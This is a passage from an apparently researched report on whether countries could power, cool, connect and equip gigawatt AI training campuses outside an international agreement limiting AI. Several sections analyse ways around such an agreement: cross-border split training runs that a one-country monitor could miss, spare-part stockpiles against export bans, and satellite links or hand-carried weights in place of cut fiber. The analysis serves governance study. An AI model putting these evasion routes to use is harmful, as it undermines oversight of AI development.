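The two companies' backlog totals aren't quite comparable, because GE Vernova's includes reservations that customers may never turn into orders. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) separates reservations from firm orders, and on firm orders alone Siemens Energy has the larger backlog. The waits agree reasonably well with the output figures. GE Vernova would need until about the beginning of 2031 to build everything on its books, and *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company is now taking reservations for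 that year. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) gives Siemens Energy's wait as three years or more. A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global that delivery times had stretched to five years across the industry.

Demand hasn't eased since the summer. In November, Siemens Energy's order book for all its products reached a record €164 billion, according to wallstreetONLINE's *164.000.000.000 Euro an Aufträgen* (2026).

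Turbine makers have been slow to expand because demand collapsed after the last boom. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, but between 2017 and 2022, GE and Siemens each had years below 10 GW. Blades also limit production. They have to survive extreme heat at high speed, and Pandey and colleagues find that four firms make almost all of the blades in the Western supply chain: Precision Castparts, Howmet, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. These firms also supply jet engine makers.

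A small country at the back of this queue probably won't get a large gas plant before 2031 or 2032. The Philippines, for example, has 10.7 GW of proposed LNG-fired plants at an early stage, probably without turbines. Argus Media reports that the country will likely bring only one more LNG-fired project, which is nearly finished, into service this decade.

A rich developer could get turbines sooner by buying another customer's delivery slot. Some buyers ordered turbines before they had a site, and there is now a market for their slots. Holbrook and colleagues cite one slot that sold for 16% above the fixed price, or 46% above it with all costs included, for delivery within a couple of years. An AI company could easily afford that, but a national utility in a poor country usually couldn't. The manufacturer would probably have to approve the transfer, and could refuse.

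Ordering piston engines is a more practical way around the queue. INNIO, the Austrian maker of the engines at Shackelford, built 3.5 GW in 2025 and plans to reach about 10 GW a year by 2030. One reference campus would take about a third of its 2025 output, a large order but one the company has shown it will accept.

The shortage may also ease. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that yearly supply of gas turbines and close substitutes will grow by over 80% by 2030, to more than 125 GW, according to Latitude Media. AlgeriaTech reports current turbine manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW a year and orders of roughly 110 GW. If orders stopped growing, supply would catch up by about the end of the decade, though manufacturers would still have a backlog to clear. A developer who started looking in 2029 might wait less than one who orders today.

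### Parts and maintenance

A gas plant that runs all year needs frequent maintenance. Caterpillar's schedule for its gas engines includes a partial overhaul after 20,000 hours and a major one after 80,000, or after 2.5 and 10 years at 8,000 hours a year. Pandey and colleagues also assume a minor service for each engine every 2,000 hours, or about 20 services a week for the reference load. Aeroderivative turbines need new parts in their hottest sections after roughly three years of continuous running, and owners usually send the core to a specialist workshop or swap it for another.

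These schedules determine how long a haven could keep its plant running if the maker's government banned exports. GE Vernova, Caterpillar and the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy are American, Siemens Energy is German, Mitsubishi is Japanese, INNIO is Austrian and the engine maker Wärtsilä is Finnish. All of those countries could plausibly join an agreement to limit AI. A ban before delivery would stop the plant from being built, while a ban after delivery would take two or three years to disrupt it.

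A careful developer could stretch that. Engine parts are small enough to stockpile, several independent firms make the common ones, and a fleet of 275 identical engines can keep running for a while by using the worst ones for spare parts. A plant with three or four large turbines is more vulnerable, because losing one cuts power by a quarter or more. Fuel cells are even worse for a haven, because their stacks last five or six years and one company, Bloom Energy, makes nearly all the fuel cells that data centers have ordered and does most of the installation and maintenance itself.

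### Solar with batteries, and power plants on ships

Solar panels avoid the need for gas and most spare parts, but they require far more equipment. In the Abu Dhabi desert, the state-owned company Masdar plans to supply 1 GW around the clock from 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries, for about $6 billion. The site would cover about 90 square kilometers.

American evidence favors gas for on-site power. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) finds that a combined-cycle plant outperforms solar with batteries for a data center, and BloombergNEF attributes renewables' very small role in on-site power to the land they need and the difficulty of running them on demand. The working example of solar with batteries is tiny, a Nevada data center that Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials run on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It was available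 99.2% of the time over seven months.

The choice between gas and solar is closer for a haven than for the United States, where gas is cheap. A country paying $10 per million Btu for LNG would save $700 million a year on fuel by using solar, enough to recover the extra cost of the solar site in about three years. Most panels and batteries come from China, which can ship them quickly, and a later embargo would do little harm to panels already installed. The solar site would also need synchronous condensers or a few engines to supply the large current that trips breakers during a short circuit. Batteries and panels supply only 1.2 to 2 times their normal current, compared with 5 to 10 times for engines and turbines.

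Off-grid solar with batteries works only where the sun is strong in every season. In northern Europe, winter output is a small fraction of summer output, so a site would need an impractical number of panels and batteries to get through December. A sunny country with empty land and no gas could use it, but hardly anyone has run a large industrial site this way yet.

Floating power plants can start delivering electricity within weeks of arriving. The Turkish company Karpowership owns a fleet of ships that can generate power from gas or oil, with a total capacity of more than 6,000 MW. It has supplied Ghana and several other African countries. Its largest ships produce around 470 MW each, so three would cover the reference load with about 40% to spare. However, those three would take up nearly a quarter of the fleet's capacity, and most of the fleet already has customers.

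The owner of a power ship can switch it off or sail it away. In October 2023 the Turkish company Karpowership cut power to Guinea-Bissau's capital over unpaid bills. A developer could avoid that by paying on time, but it couldn't stop the Turkish government from ordering the ships home. Power ships would serve a haven best as temporary power until permanent engines arrive.

### Which countries this route helps

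On-site gas helps most where a country has plenty of gas and a poor grid. Nigeria is the clearest case, with the largest gas reserves in Africa. A campus would need less than 5% of the country's gas production. Unpaid gas bills keep many Nigerian power stations idle, but a developer paying in dollars would avoid that problem. The big exporters in the Gulf, Central Asia and North Africa also have the gas, and some have grids that could supply part of the power.

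Coastal countries without gas can fuel on-site plants if they have or can rent an LNG terminal, but they depend on sellers. The United States, Qatar and Australia supply most of the world's LNG, and an agreement that bound the United States and Australia could make cargoes scarce or expensive. Landlocked countries without gas or a pipeline gain very little from on-site plants, since trucks can't carry enough gas.

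The wait for generating equipment limits all of these countries. Unless a developer starting now can rent generators or buy someone else's order, it would wait 15 to 24 months for engines, then spend up to ten months installing the larger kinds. It would also have to build a pipeline in the meantime. Full power is therefore two to three years away at best, so a country relying on on-site gas will usually be rated "feasible with dedicated power" instead of "feasible now". Russia and Iran build their own turbines and depend less on Western manufacturers.

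Kenya fails the grid tests and produces no gas, so powering a gigawatt cluster on its coast with gas would require an import terminal, about 275 engines and a tanker delivery every 19 days.

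## Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity a campus uses turns into heat, so the reference load needs equipment that can move about 1,000 MW of heat outdoors, even on the hottest afternoon of the year. Critics often object that this cooling takes more water than a hot, dry country can spare.

### How the heat gets out

Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, follows the heat through three loops:

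1. Liquid, usually treated water, flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and leaves the rack warm.
2. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop of water. In many data centers a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, cools this loop.
3. A third loop carries the heat outdoors, where a tower or a cooler releases it into the air.

Some newer designs drop the chiller and combine the last two loops. The indoor loops circulate the same water for years, so they need little beyond the first filling, which Masanet's rule of thumb puts at 4,000 to 12,000 cubic meters for 800 MW of IT power. A site's water use therefore depends almost entirely on how it releases heat outdoors.

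An evaporative tower sprays warm water into moving air, and the part that evaporates carries the heat away. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over closed pipes. An adiabatic cooler is a dry cooler that mists the incoming air with water on hot days. Developers often describe a site as "closed-loop", but Masanet warns that such a site may still use water, because some towers spray water over the outside of closed pipes.

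A dry cooler can bring the coolant down to about 5°C above the air temperature. A tower can approach the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that evaporation can reach, which depends on humidity as well as heat. The wet-bulb temperature is about 24°C in desert air at 45°C and 15% humidity, and about 30°C on a humid coast at 35°C and 70% humidity. A tower can therefore produce colder coolant in the desert than on the coast, while the opposite is true of a dry cooler.

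Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated cooling towers and dry coolers in 57 cities. Towers could cool the racks without a chiller for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone if the coolant entered them at 33°C. Dry coolers needed coolant at 49°C to do the same. Abu Dhabi was the only city that needed warmer coolant, at 34°C for towers and 50°C for dry coolers.

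Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips accept coolant at up to 45°C, which would let dry coolers work almost all year on 77% of the world's land. Most servers with the older H100 chips are cooled by air, which has to be much cooler than 45°C, so a desert country that could get only H100s would run chillers for much of the summer.

### How much water the reference load would use

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. Some operators count all the water they take in, and others count only what evaporates. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat, so removing a kilowatt-hour by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 liters. The real figure can be higher, because chillers add their own heat and towers drain some water to keep minerals from building up. In cool weather it is lower, because much of the heat warms the air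 instead of evaporating water.

Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, use a range of 1.8 to 3.0 liters per kWh for evaporative cooling in hot climates. For the reference load:

- 800 MW × 24 hours = 19.2 million kWh of IT energy a day.
- At 1.8 liters per kWh, that takes 34.6 million liters, or about 35,000 cubic meters a day.
- At 3.0 liters per kWh, it takes about 58,000 cubic meters a day.

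Zhang and colleagues found a similar upper limit. Their values ranged from 0.38 to 2.63 liters and were highest in hot, dry places. Operators can cut total water use sharply by running the sprays only in warm weather. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' medians across climates and coolant temperatures.

| Cooling method | Liters per kWh of IT energy | Reference load, cubic meters a day |
|---|---|---|
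| Evaporative, hot climate, high estimate | 3.0 | 58,000 |
| Evaporative, hot climate, low estimate | 1.8 | 35,000 |
| Evaporative above 1°C, median | 1.21 | 23,000 |
| Evaporative above 20°C, median | 0.37 | 7,100 |
| Evaporative above 30°C, median | 0.03 | 500 |
| Dry | 0 | almost none after the first filling |

A desert site would save less because it would spend far more hours above 30°C than the median climate does. A hybrid system can still save a lot of water in practice. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a 24-month trial by a US national laboratory in which a hybrid cooler cut a data center's WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 liters without raising its energy use.

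### What dry cooling costs in electricity

Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026), in *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers*, cite a technology company's figures for Central Europe, where peak PUE was 1.35 with dry cooling backed by chillers and 1.10 with evaporation. At those ratios, a site with 800 MW of IT load would draw 1,080 MW at peak with dry cooling and 880 MW with evaporation. If the site could draw only 1,000 MW, it could support 741 MW of IT load with dry cooling or 909 MW with evaporation.

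The energy penalty of dry cooling is much smaller over a whole year. Zhang and colleagues found an annual PUE of 1.07 to 1.19 for dry cooling. This was lower than the figure for evaporative cooling in about three quarters of the cases they simulated, partly because they assumed that a tower's spray pumps run constantly. But a developer has to build enough generation for the peak, and the 200 MW difference would take about 50 more piston engines of the size used earlier, before spares.

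The developer could also slow the chips in hot weather. Ren and colleagues expect the hot spells to last 5 to 12 hours a day over several months. If PUE rose to 1.35 for 12 hours a day over four months, and the campus cut IT power from 800 to 741 MW in those hours to stay within 1,000 MW, it would lose about 1.2% of its computing for the year. At a PUE of 1.5 in those hours, it would lose 2.8%.

Khazna, an Emirati data center company, claims a PUE of about 1.5 even in extreme heat, against a regional average of 1.8, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*. A 1 GW campus that ran at 1.8 all year would have 556 MW for computing. In a hot country, the quality of the cooling system could therefore matter more than the choice between water and air cooling.

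### What large sites have disclosed

None of the three largest campuses operating in late 2026 relies on evaporative towers. New Carlisle draws outside air through its buildings (Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*). According to the *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the site needs no cooling water from October to March and uses it for only a few hours on an average day in the other months. AWS withdrew 91.7 million liters of water in all of Indiana in 2025, an average of about 250 cubic meters a day.

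That figure covers only part of a summer at New Carlisle, where Epoch AI estimates the first 398 MW started running in June. If all the water went there and the chips ran at full power, the WUE was about 0.05 liters per kWh. Even at twice that rate, the reference load would use under 2,000 cubic meters a day. A haven might not be able to copy the design, though, because Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips are packed more densely (*Methodology*).

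Sources disagree about the cooling equipment at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists only air-cooled condensers and chillers. Bontigui and Patel (2026), in *From Tokens to Burgers*, counted about 130 dry coolers and 135 adiabatic units when the site was approaching 400 MW. They estimated that the site would evaporate 267 million gallons a year, or about 2,800 cubic meters a day. At the same rate, 0.41 liters per kWh, the reference load would evaporate about 7,900 cubic meters a day.

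Utility bills provide better evidence of water use at the older Colossus 1. In *What a year's worth of xAI power bills tell us* (2025), the Daily Memphian reported that the site's use peaked at about 381,000 gallons (1,440 cubic meters) a day in August and early September 2025. Early projections had put it above a million gallons a day.

Abilene uses air-cooled chillers. Its cooling system reportedly needs about a million gallons (3,800 cubic meters) for the first filling, close to the low end of Masanet's rule (Austin Chronicle's *Texas is still in drought and AI data centers are quietly guzzling*). At least six of OpenAI's seven US Stargate sites will use closed-loop systems that don't evaporate water, a choice that Epoch AI attributes to public concern (*OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*).

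Water requests for other planned data centers have been much larger. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li et al., 2026) found peak requests as high as 8 million gallons (30,000 cubic meters) a day. That is close to the low estimate for the reference load in a hot climate.

### Water for the power plant

The power plant that supplies the campus may also use water. Piston engines and simple-cycle gas turbines need almost none. A combined-cycle plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 0.75 liters per kWh, which adds 18,000 cubic meters a day for the reference load. Coal and nuclear plants with towers evaporate about 2.5 liters per kWh, or 60,000 cubic meters a day, which is more than the campus would use even in a desert. All of these plants can use dry cooling instead, but they lose some output in hot weather.

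Dry cooling moves some of the campus's water use to the power plant because it uses more electricity. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) concludes that dry cooling is most attractive when the site's PUE stays at or below 1.5. The water saving can disappear if the power comes from a region that is itself short of water. With combined-cycle gas, dry cooling clearly uses less water overall. A PUE increase of 0.25 adds about 0.2 liters at the plant for each kilowatt-hour of computing, while dry cooling saves at least 1.8 liters at a hot site.

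### Does water rule out hot, dry countries?

Syed and colleagues argue against building in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates scores 4.82 out of 5 on a widely used index of water stress, temperatures near the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi reach 50°C, and desalination supplies 42% of drinking water. Syed and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which more computing requires more cooling water, and therefore more desalination and more energy.

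The loop exists, but it is very small. A modern reverse-osmosis plant, which pushes seawater through a membrane, uses about 3.5 kWh per cubic meter:

- 35,000 cubic meters × 3.5 kWh = 122,500 kWh a day.
- Dividing by 24 hours gives about 5 MW.

Desalinating the high estimate of 58,000 cubic meters would take about 8 MW. Older plants that boil seawater use perhaps four times as much energy, or about 20 MW for the lower volume. Evaporative cooling can save up to 200 MW at the peak, so a coastal campus with limited power would benefit from desalinating water and evaporating it.

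The index is also a poor guide to a coastal site, because it compares water use with the supply from rivers and aquifers and ignores seawater. A coastal site is limited by desalination and pipeline capacity. At $1,000 to $2,000 per cubic meter of daily capacity, a desalination plant for the high estimate would cost about $60 million to $115 million, a tiny part of the cost of the campus. Abu Dhabi's Taweelah plant can produce about 900,000 cubic meters a day, so 35,000 would be under 4% of its output. That is still as much as 70,000 people use at the Emirati rate of 500 liters a day each, and a government would have to build extra capacity or divert the water from other users.

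Moving the water inland also takes little power. Riyadh is about 400 km from the Gulf and 600 meters above it, and pumping 35,000 cubic meters a day there would take roughly 6 to 9 MW, depending on the pipe's width. But a new pipeline of that length could easily take longer to build than the campus.

Treated sewage is an alternative near any large city, and about 200,000 people produce enough to meet the low estimate. Khazna says it relies heavily on recycled water. Wastewater Digest's *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027* reports that xAI has planned an $80 million plant in Memphis that could treat up to 13 million gallons (49,000 cubic meters) a day. That much water would cover the reference load at 2.5 liters per kWh.

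A coastal site could run seawater through heat exchangers instead of evaporating water. Carrying away 1,000 MW with a 10°C rise takes about 24 cubic meters of seawater a second, almost all of which goes back to the sea. Gulf seawater can reach 35°C in summer, which is cool enough for chips that accept coolant at 45°C but not for older ones.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called cooling "the gating factor" for large Gulf data centers, according to The National's *Experts say Middle East tech boom poses challenges for energy and water*. His warning is fair for power and equipment, but it doesn't show that water rules out the region, because a developer can buy water or use dry cooling, which takes more electricity.

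### Where water does bind

Water is a tighter limit far from the sea, where farms and towns already use all the available river water or groundwater. The low estimate adds up to 12.6 million cubic meters a year, enough to irrigate about 1,300 hectares of a crop that needs a meter of water. A government could buy out that much farmland. Otherwise, the campus has to use dry cooling, and its power supply should allow for up to 200 MW more at the peak. This is a small added difficulty in a country with plenty of gas, but it could rule out the campus where firm power is already scarce. Cold countries largely avoid the choice because outside air does most of the cooling. In countries that rely on hydropower, drought mainly threatens the electricity supply.

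Municipal supply is a problem even in wet regions, because pipes and treatment works have to meet demand on the hottest day. Han and colleagues found that data centers' peak use is often six times their daily average and sometimes more than ten times. An adiabatic system that averages 5,000 cubic meters a day could therefore need 30,000 during a heatwave, when household use also peaks. Storing a day's water at that rate would take the equivalent of 12 Olympic pools, which is practical, but a heatwave can last for weeks.

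Water shortages at American sites can last for years. In Newton County, Georgia, a data center asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". In Indiana, a project to expand supply and wastewater treatment for one industrial district will take about six years and cost more than $1 billion. A data center there may have to run below full capacity until 2031, when its 8 million gallons a day become available. Finding a new source and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more, according to Han and colleagues. A campus that had to meet the two-year limit for "feasible now" couldn't wait for new supplies, so it would have to open with dry cooling or recycled water.

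Local opposition can limit a cluster before the water supply does. Memphis gets all its drinking water from one aquifer, and residents had pressed industrial users to switch to recycled water, according to E&E News' *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*. xAI started its recycling plant in October 2025, then paused it to concentrate on Colossus 2. After meeting the mayor and the local utility, the company committed to restarting work in 2027. A government determined to host a haven could overrule such objections, but dry cooling would remove most of the reason for them while reducing the campus's computing by a few percent.

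## Fiber links and the delivery of hardware

A developer with power and cooling still has to connect the campus to fiber networks and fill it with equipment. Fiber links and chips are fairly easy to provide, but power equipment is much harder to transport.

### What each network carries

Engineers measure network speed in bits per second. A gigabit (Gbit) is a billion bits, a terabit (Tbit) is a thousand gigabits, and eight bits make a byte. A training campus can depend on networks at three scales.

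| Network | Total speed | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the site | about 340,000 Tbit/s | partial results, many times a second |
| Between sites that share a training run | a few to several hundred Tbit/s | corrections to the model, every few seconds |
| To the outside world | 0.1 Tbit/s (100 Gbit/s) is enough | training data, backup copies, the finished model |

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the internal network at its Fairwater campuses runs at 800 Gbit/s per chip. The first row is that speed multiplied by the roughly 430,000 chips that 800 MW of IT power can run. The developer buys this network along with the servers, so the host country's telecom companies are not involved.

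Traffic between the cluster and the outside world is small by comparison. NVIDIA's reference case for its newest racks is a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 100 trillion tokens in a month. A token is a fragment of a word, about four bytes of text, so 100 trillion tokens take up about 400 terabytes (TB). A 100 Gbit/s link running at full speed moves 45 TB an hour and could deliver that text in about nine hours.

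| Item | Size | Time at 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, 100 trillion tokens | 400 TB | 9 hours |
| Ten million hours of video at 2 Mbit/s | 9,000 TB | 8 days |
| One full checkpoint, at 12 bytes per parameter | 120 TB | 2.7 hours |
| Finished weights, at 1 to 2 bytes per parameter | 10–20 TB | 13 to 27 minutes |

Most checkpoints never leave the site. A developer that sent one checkpoint abroad every day would use the link about a ninth of the time. The training text would fit on 53 of the 7.68 TB drives that Lenovo offers for its AI servers, so a courier could carry it in by plane.

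Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, propose building data centers where energy is plentiful and sending the work there over fiber. They estimate that moving data takes about 0.06 kWh per gigabyte. At that rate, delivering the training text would take 24 MWh, which the reference load uses in under two minutes. They also report that operators have switched on only about half the capacity of the submarine cables already laid, so 100 Gbit/s should be easy to rent on most routes.

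A remote site is worse placed to serve users because of signal delay and the risk of cable cuts. Bandwidth is not a problem, since 100 Gbit/s could carry text conversations with a million people at once, even at a generous 100 kbit/s per person. A signal takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 km through fiber and back. Someone reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice, but an AI agent that made 1,000 requests one after another would spend 100 seconds waiting. A cut cable also stops the service immediately, whereas a training run with its data on local disks keeps going. A haven developer would therefore do better to send the finished weights to smaller sites near its users.

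### Training one model at several sites

The usual way to share a run between sites is data parallelism:

1. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of a batch of training data.
2. Each site calculates a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every parameter.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the same average, so the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

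Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta has trained models this way on 100,000 chips in several buildings since Llama 4. Only 11.3% of the traffic crossed between buildings. Other ways of dividing the work, such as splitting a single layer's calculations among many chips, need much faster links, so Meta keeps them within one part of a building. The arrangement matters more as distances grow. In tests and simulations, a better arrangement sped up training by up to 65% compared with Meta's production setup.

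Longer distances look practical too. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart (GeekWire, *What is an AI superfactory?*). Scott Guthrie, the company's cloud chief, said the network carries up to 400 Tbit/s (quoted in Lockwood, *Multicluster training*). Atlanta alone has an estimated 636 MW of IT power (Epoch AI, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*). The network is only weak evidence that a single training run can be split between the campuses, because Microsoft can also use it to run different jobs at each, which is much easier. OpenAI and Google have also trained models across data centers, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the distances are not public.

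Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines an extreme case, a 10 GW training run spread across 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Neighboring sites would need 6,000 Tbit/s of bandwidth between them, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

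The same method gives an estimate for the reference load, split into two 500 MW sites that train NVIDIA's 10-trillion-parameter model:

- At two bytes per parameter, each gradient is 20 TB, or 160 Tbit.
- Epoch AI's rule for the largest useful batch gives about 250 million tokens, so the month-long run has about 400,000 batches of 6.4 seconds each.
- If the chips wait during the exchange, and it may add only 5% to the run, it has to finish in 0.32 seconds. That takes 500 Tbit/s.
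- If the exchange overlaps completely with the calculations, it can take the full 6.4 seconds, and 25 Tbit/s is enough.

Meta's software overlaps most of the exchange, so the actual requirement is probably closer to the lower figure. Distance adds little delay. NVIDIA says the delay between regions is often 20 milliseconds or more, which is a tiny fraction of 6.4 seconds.

On land, one pair of fibers carries about 50 Tbit/s, so ten pairs would cover even the higher figure of 500 Tbit/s. A 500 km cable would cost around $30 million at Epoch AI's prices. Under the sea, 500 Tbit/s would fill two and a half cables like MAREA, so splitting the cluster across open water would be practical only if communication overlapped well with computation or the training method sent less data.

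Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo method reduces the bandwidth needed to train one model across several data centers. Each site trains its own copy semi-independently and sends one of the model's 24 fragments at every step, so each parameter is synchronized once every 24 steps. A central program merges whatever arrives without waiting for slow sites. In simulated training across eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for the conventional method (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). The team also trained a real 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

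Scaled up in proportion to 10 trillion parameters, that would be about 2 to 4 Tbit/s, a small share of one modern submarine cable's capacity. But this is an extrapolation of about 800-fold, and nobody has published a test near that size. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, but its largest comparison used 9 billion parameters. Over ordinary home connections, at 60 Mbit/s, conventional data parallelism would take 5,000 years to train a model of 671 billion parameters (Epoch AI, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*).

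### Could a small country split the gigawatt?

A country could protect its grid by splitting the campus into four 250 MW blocks a few hundred kilometers apart, each with a much smaller grid connection. Splitting the campus wouldn't add generating capacity, so Kenya would still lack the firm capacity to run it.

Splitting a training run across borders helps more, because it pools several countries' spare power. Three or four neighbors with about 300 MW each could together host a run that none could power alone. Each would rate "feasible only below a gigawatt", so a monitor that checked one country at a time could miss the combined run.

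The drawback is that any one of those governments could shut down its part. With ordinary data parallelism, the run would then stall until engineers reorganized it, while with Decoupled DiLoCo the other sites would keep training. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus while they can get one, because several sites require more engineering, permits and crews. A haven developer with no single suitable site might accept the extra work. Most of a gigawatt campus's ordinary work, such as running experiments and producing synthetic data, doesn't need a fast link between sites.

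### Separate routes and the Red Sea cuts

Losing the outside link wouldn't stop a training run, but it would cut off customers and researchers working from abroad. Developers therefore rent capacity on separate routes. Tanner's *SEA-ME-WE 5 connectivity to Pakistan restored after latest failure* reports that the submarine cable's link to Karachi was down for ten days. A route that fails for ten days once a year is down 2.7% of the time. Two independent routes would both be down for about seven hours a year on average, and three would all be down for about 11 minutes.

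That arithmetic works only if the routes fail independently, and in the Red Sea they don't. In 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen damaged a ship, which broke three cables as it dragged its anchor for two weeks before sinking. Repairs took six months. On September 6, 2025, four cables failed. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin 2026) reports that three took five months to repair and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

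The Red Sea cable cuts slowed more connections than they severed because networks rerouted much of the traffic. Fortune's *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (2025) reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks found degraded service in several countries, including India and Pakistan, and that Microsoft warned of longer delays in the Middle East. For a campus in East Africa or Pakistan, all cables through the Red Sea should count as one route.

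Repairs take so long there because a ship needs a permit to enter the waters and must stay still while it works. The same problems delay new cables. Mauldin lists five systems whose completion is on hold, including 2Africa and SeaMeWe-6. Google and Meta are among the companies affected (Insurance Journal's *Google, Meta Delay Red Sea Cables as Security Risks Rattle Plans* (2025)). In the Persian Gulf, the French builder Alcatel Submarine Networks suspended work in 2026 with its ship stranded in a Saudi port, according to Total Telecom's *War in Iran sees 2Africa's Pearls extension paused*.

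About 400 submarine cables carry more than 95% of global internet traffic, according to Insurance Journal. Telecom companies used to own most of them jointly, but content companies such as Google now build many for their own use. TeleGeography's *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026* forecast nearly 40 new cables in 2026, worth roughly $6 billion. Only a few firms, mostly in France, the United States, Japan and China, make and lay long cables.

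Repair capacity is scarcer still. Nikolich and Gallo (2026), in *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?*, count about 22 repair ships for 150 to 200 faults a year, and CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership* warns that the fleet is getting old. The fleet can handle scattered accidents but not several at once. Vietnam, for example, waited nine months for full service after five of its cables were damaged in early 2023. Nikolich and Gallo also worry that the United States relies partly on Chinese repair ships, whose owners could refuse to sail. A haven would face the same risk from every country that had signed an agreement.

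Cutting off a cluster's fiber links would be a weak way to stop it. Operators could still control the site remotely by satellite. The finished weights would take about two days to send at 1 Gbit/s, and they would also fit on three pocket-sized drives.

### Racks are light enough to fly

A current Nvidia rack, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 chips and draws 135 kW according to Lenovo. Its predecessor weighs 1.36 tonnes (TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*), and the newer rack is probably similar. For the reference load:

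- 800 MW ÷ 135 kW is about 5,900 racks.
- At 1.4 tonnes each, they weigh about 8,300 tonnes, or 10,000 tonnes with a fifth added for packaging.
- A Boeing 747-8 freighter carries about 130 tonnes, so the racks would fill 77 flights.

This slightly overstates the number, because storage and network equipment outside the racks use some of the 800 MW. The next generation takes up even less space. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes cooling for 227 kW per rack, which implies about 3,500 racks. Each rack is 2.3 meters tall, with a base of 1.2 by 0.6 meters (GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*).

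At Epoch AI's figure of $3 million a rack, the 5,900 current racks would cost about $18 billion. Air freight at $5 to $10 a kilogram would add $50 million to $100 million, well under 1% of that. A landlocked country could fly the racks in through any airport that can handle large freighters. If its runways are too short, about 500 trucks could bring them from an airport in a neighboring country.

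### Transformers and turbines are not

The heaviest single piece matters more than the total weight. These are typical figures:

| Equipment | Heaviest piece | Pieces for the reference load | How it travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing rack | 1.4 tonnes | 5,900 | aircraft or ordinary truck |
| 4.25 MW piston engine with generator | about 50 tonnes | 275 | ship, then heavy trailer |
| 400 MVA transformer, without its oil | about 250 tonnes | 4 | ship, barge, rail or multi-axle trailer |
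| 400 MW gas turbine | 300–450 tonnes | 3 or more | ship, barge or multi-axle trailer |

The largest cargo aircraft in regular service, the Antonov An-124, carries up to about 150 tonnes, so the big transformers and turbines have to come by sea. From the port, they travel by road on trailers with dozens of axles to spread the weight. A convoy can exceed 400 tonnes, ten times the weight of a full truck in Europe, and often moves at walking pace. Engineers have to check every bridge, tunnel, bend and overhead wire on the route, then modify or bypass any that the convoy can't pass. River barges avoid most of this work if the water stays deep enough in the dry season.

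Mountains make it much harder to deliver large equipment, because a convoy 50 meters long can't get around a hairpin bend. Thin air also reduces the output of gas turbines by roughly a tenth per 1,000 meters of altitude. But a country with large dams has probably moved equipment of this size before, and the road to an existing power station is the obvious route to consider first.

A developer can also order smaller pieces. Three single-phase transformers of about 100 tonnes each can replace one large unit, a common choice for remote hydropower plants, and some manufacturers ship large transformers in parts and assemble them on site. Using piston engines replaces a few very heavy loads with 275 manageable ones. Solar panels and batteries come in the smallest pieces, all of which fit on trucks. But the 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries in the Abu Dhabi design would weigh roughly 420,000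 tonnes and fill about 14,000 trucks, or 26 a day for 18 months.

Delivery is therefore unlikely to rule out a country with money. Strengthening a road can take a year or more, but crews can do it during the two to four years that a large transformer takes to arrive. A landlocked country's more serious weakness is political, because the transformers need a neighbor's port and roads, and nearly all the fiber crosses a neighbor's land. One neighbor that joined an agreement could hold up both, though a country with several borders has more alternative routes.

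### Spare parts keep the campus dependent

Hardware in a large cluster fails every day. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one per chip every six years. Restarting clears many of these interruptions, but some parts fail permanently.

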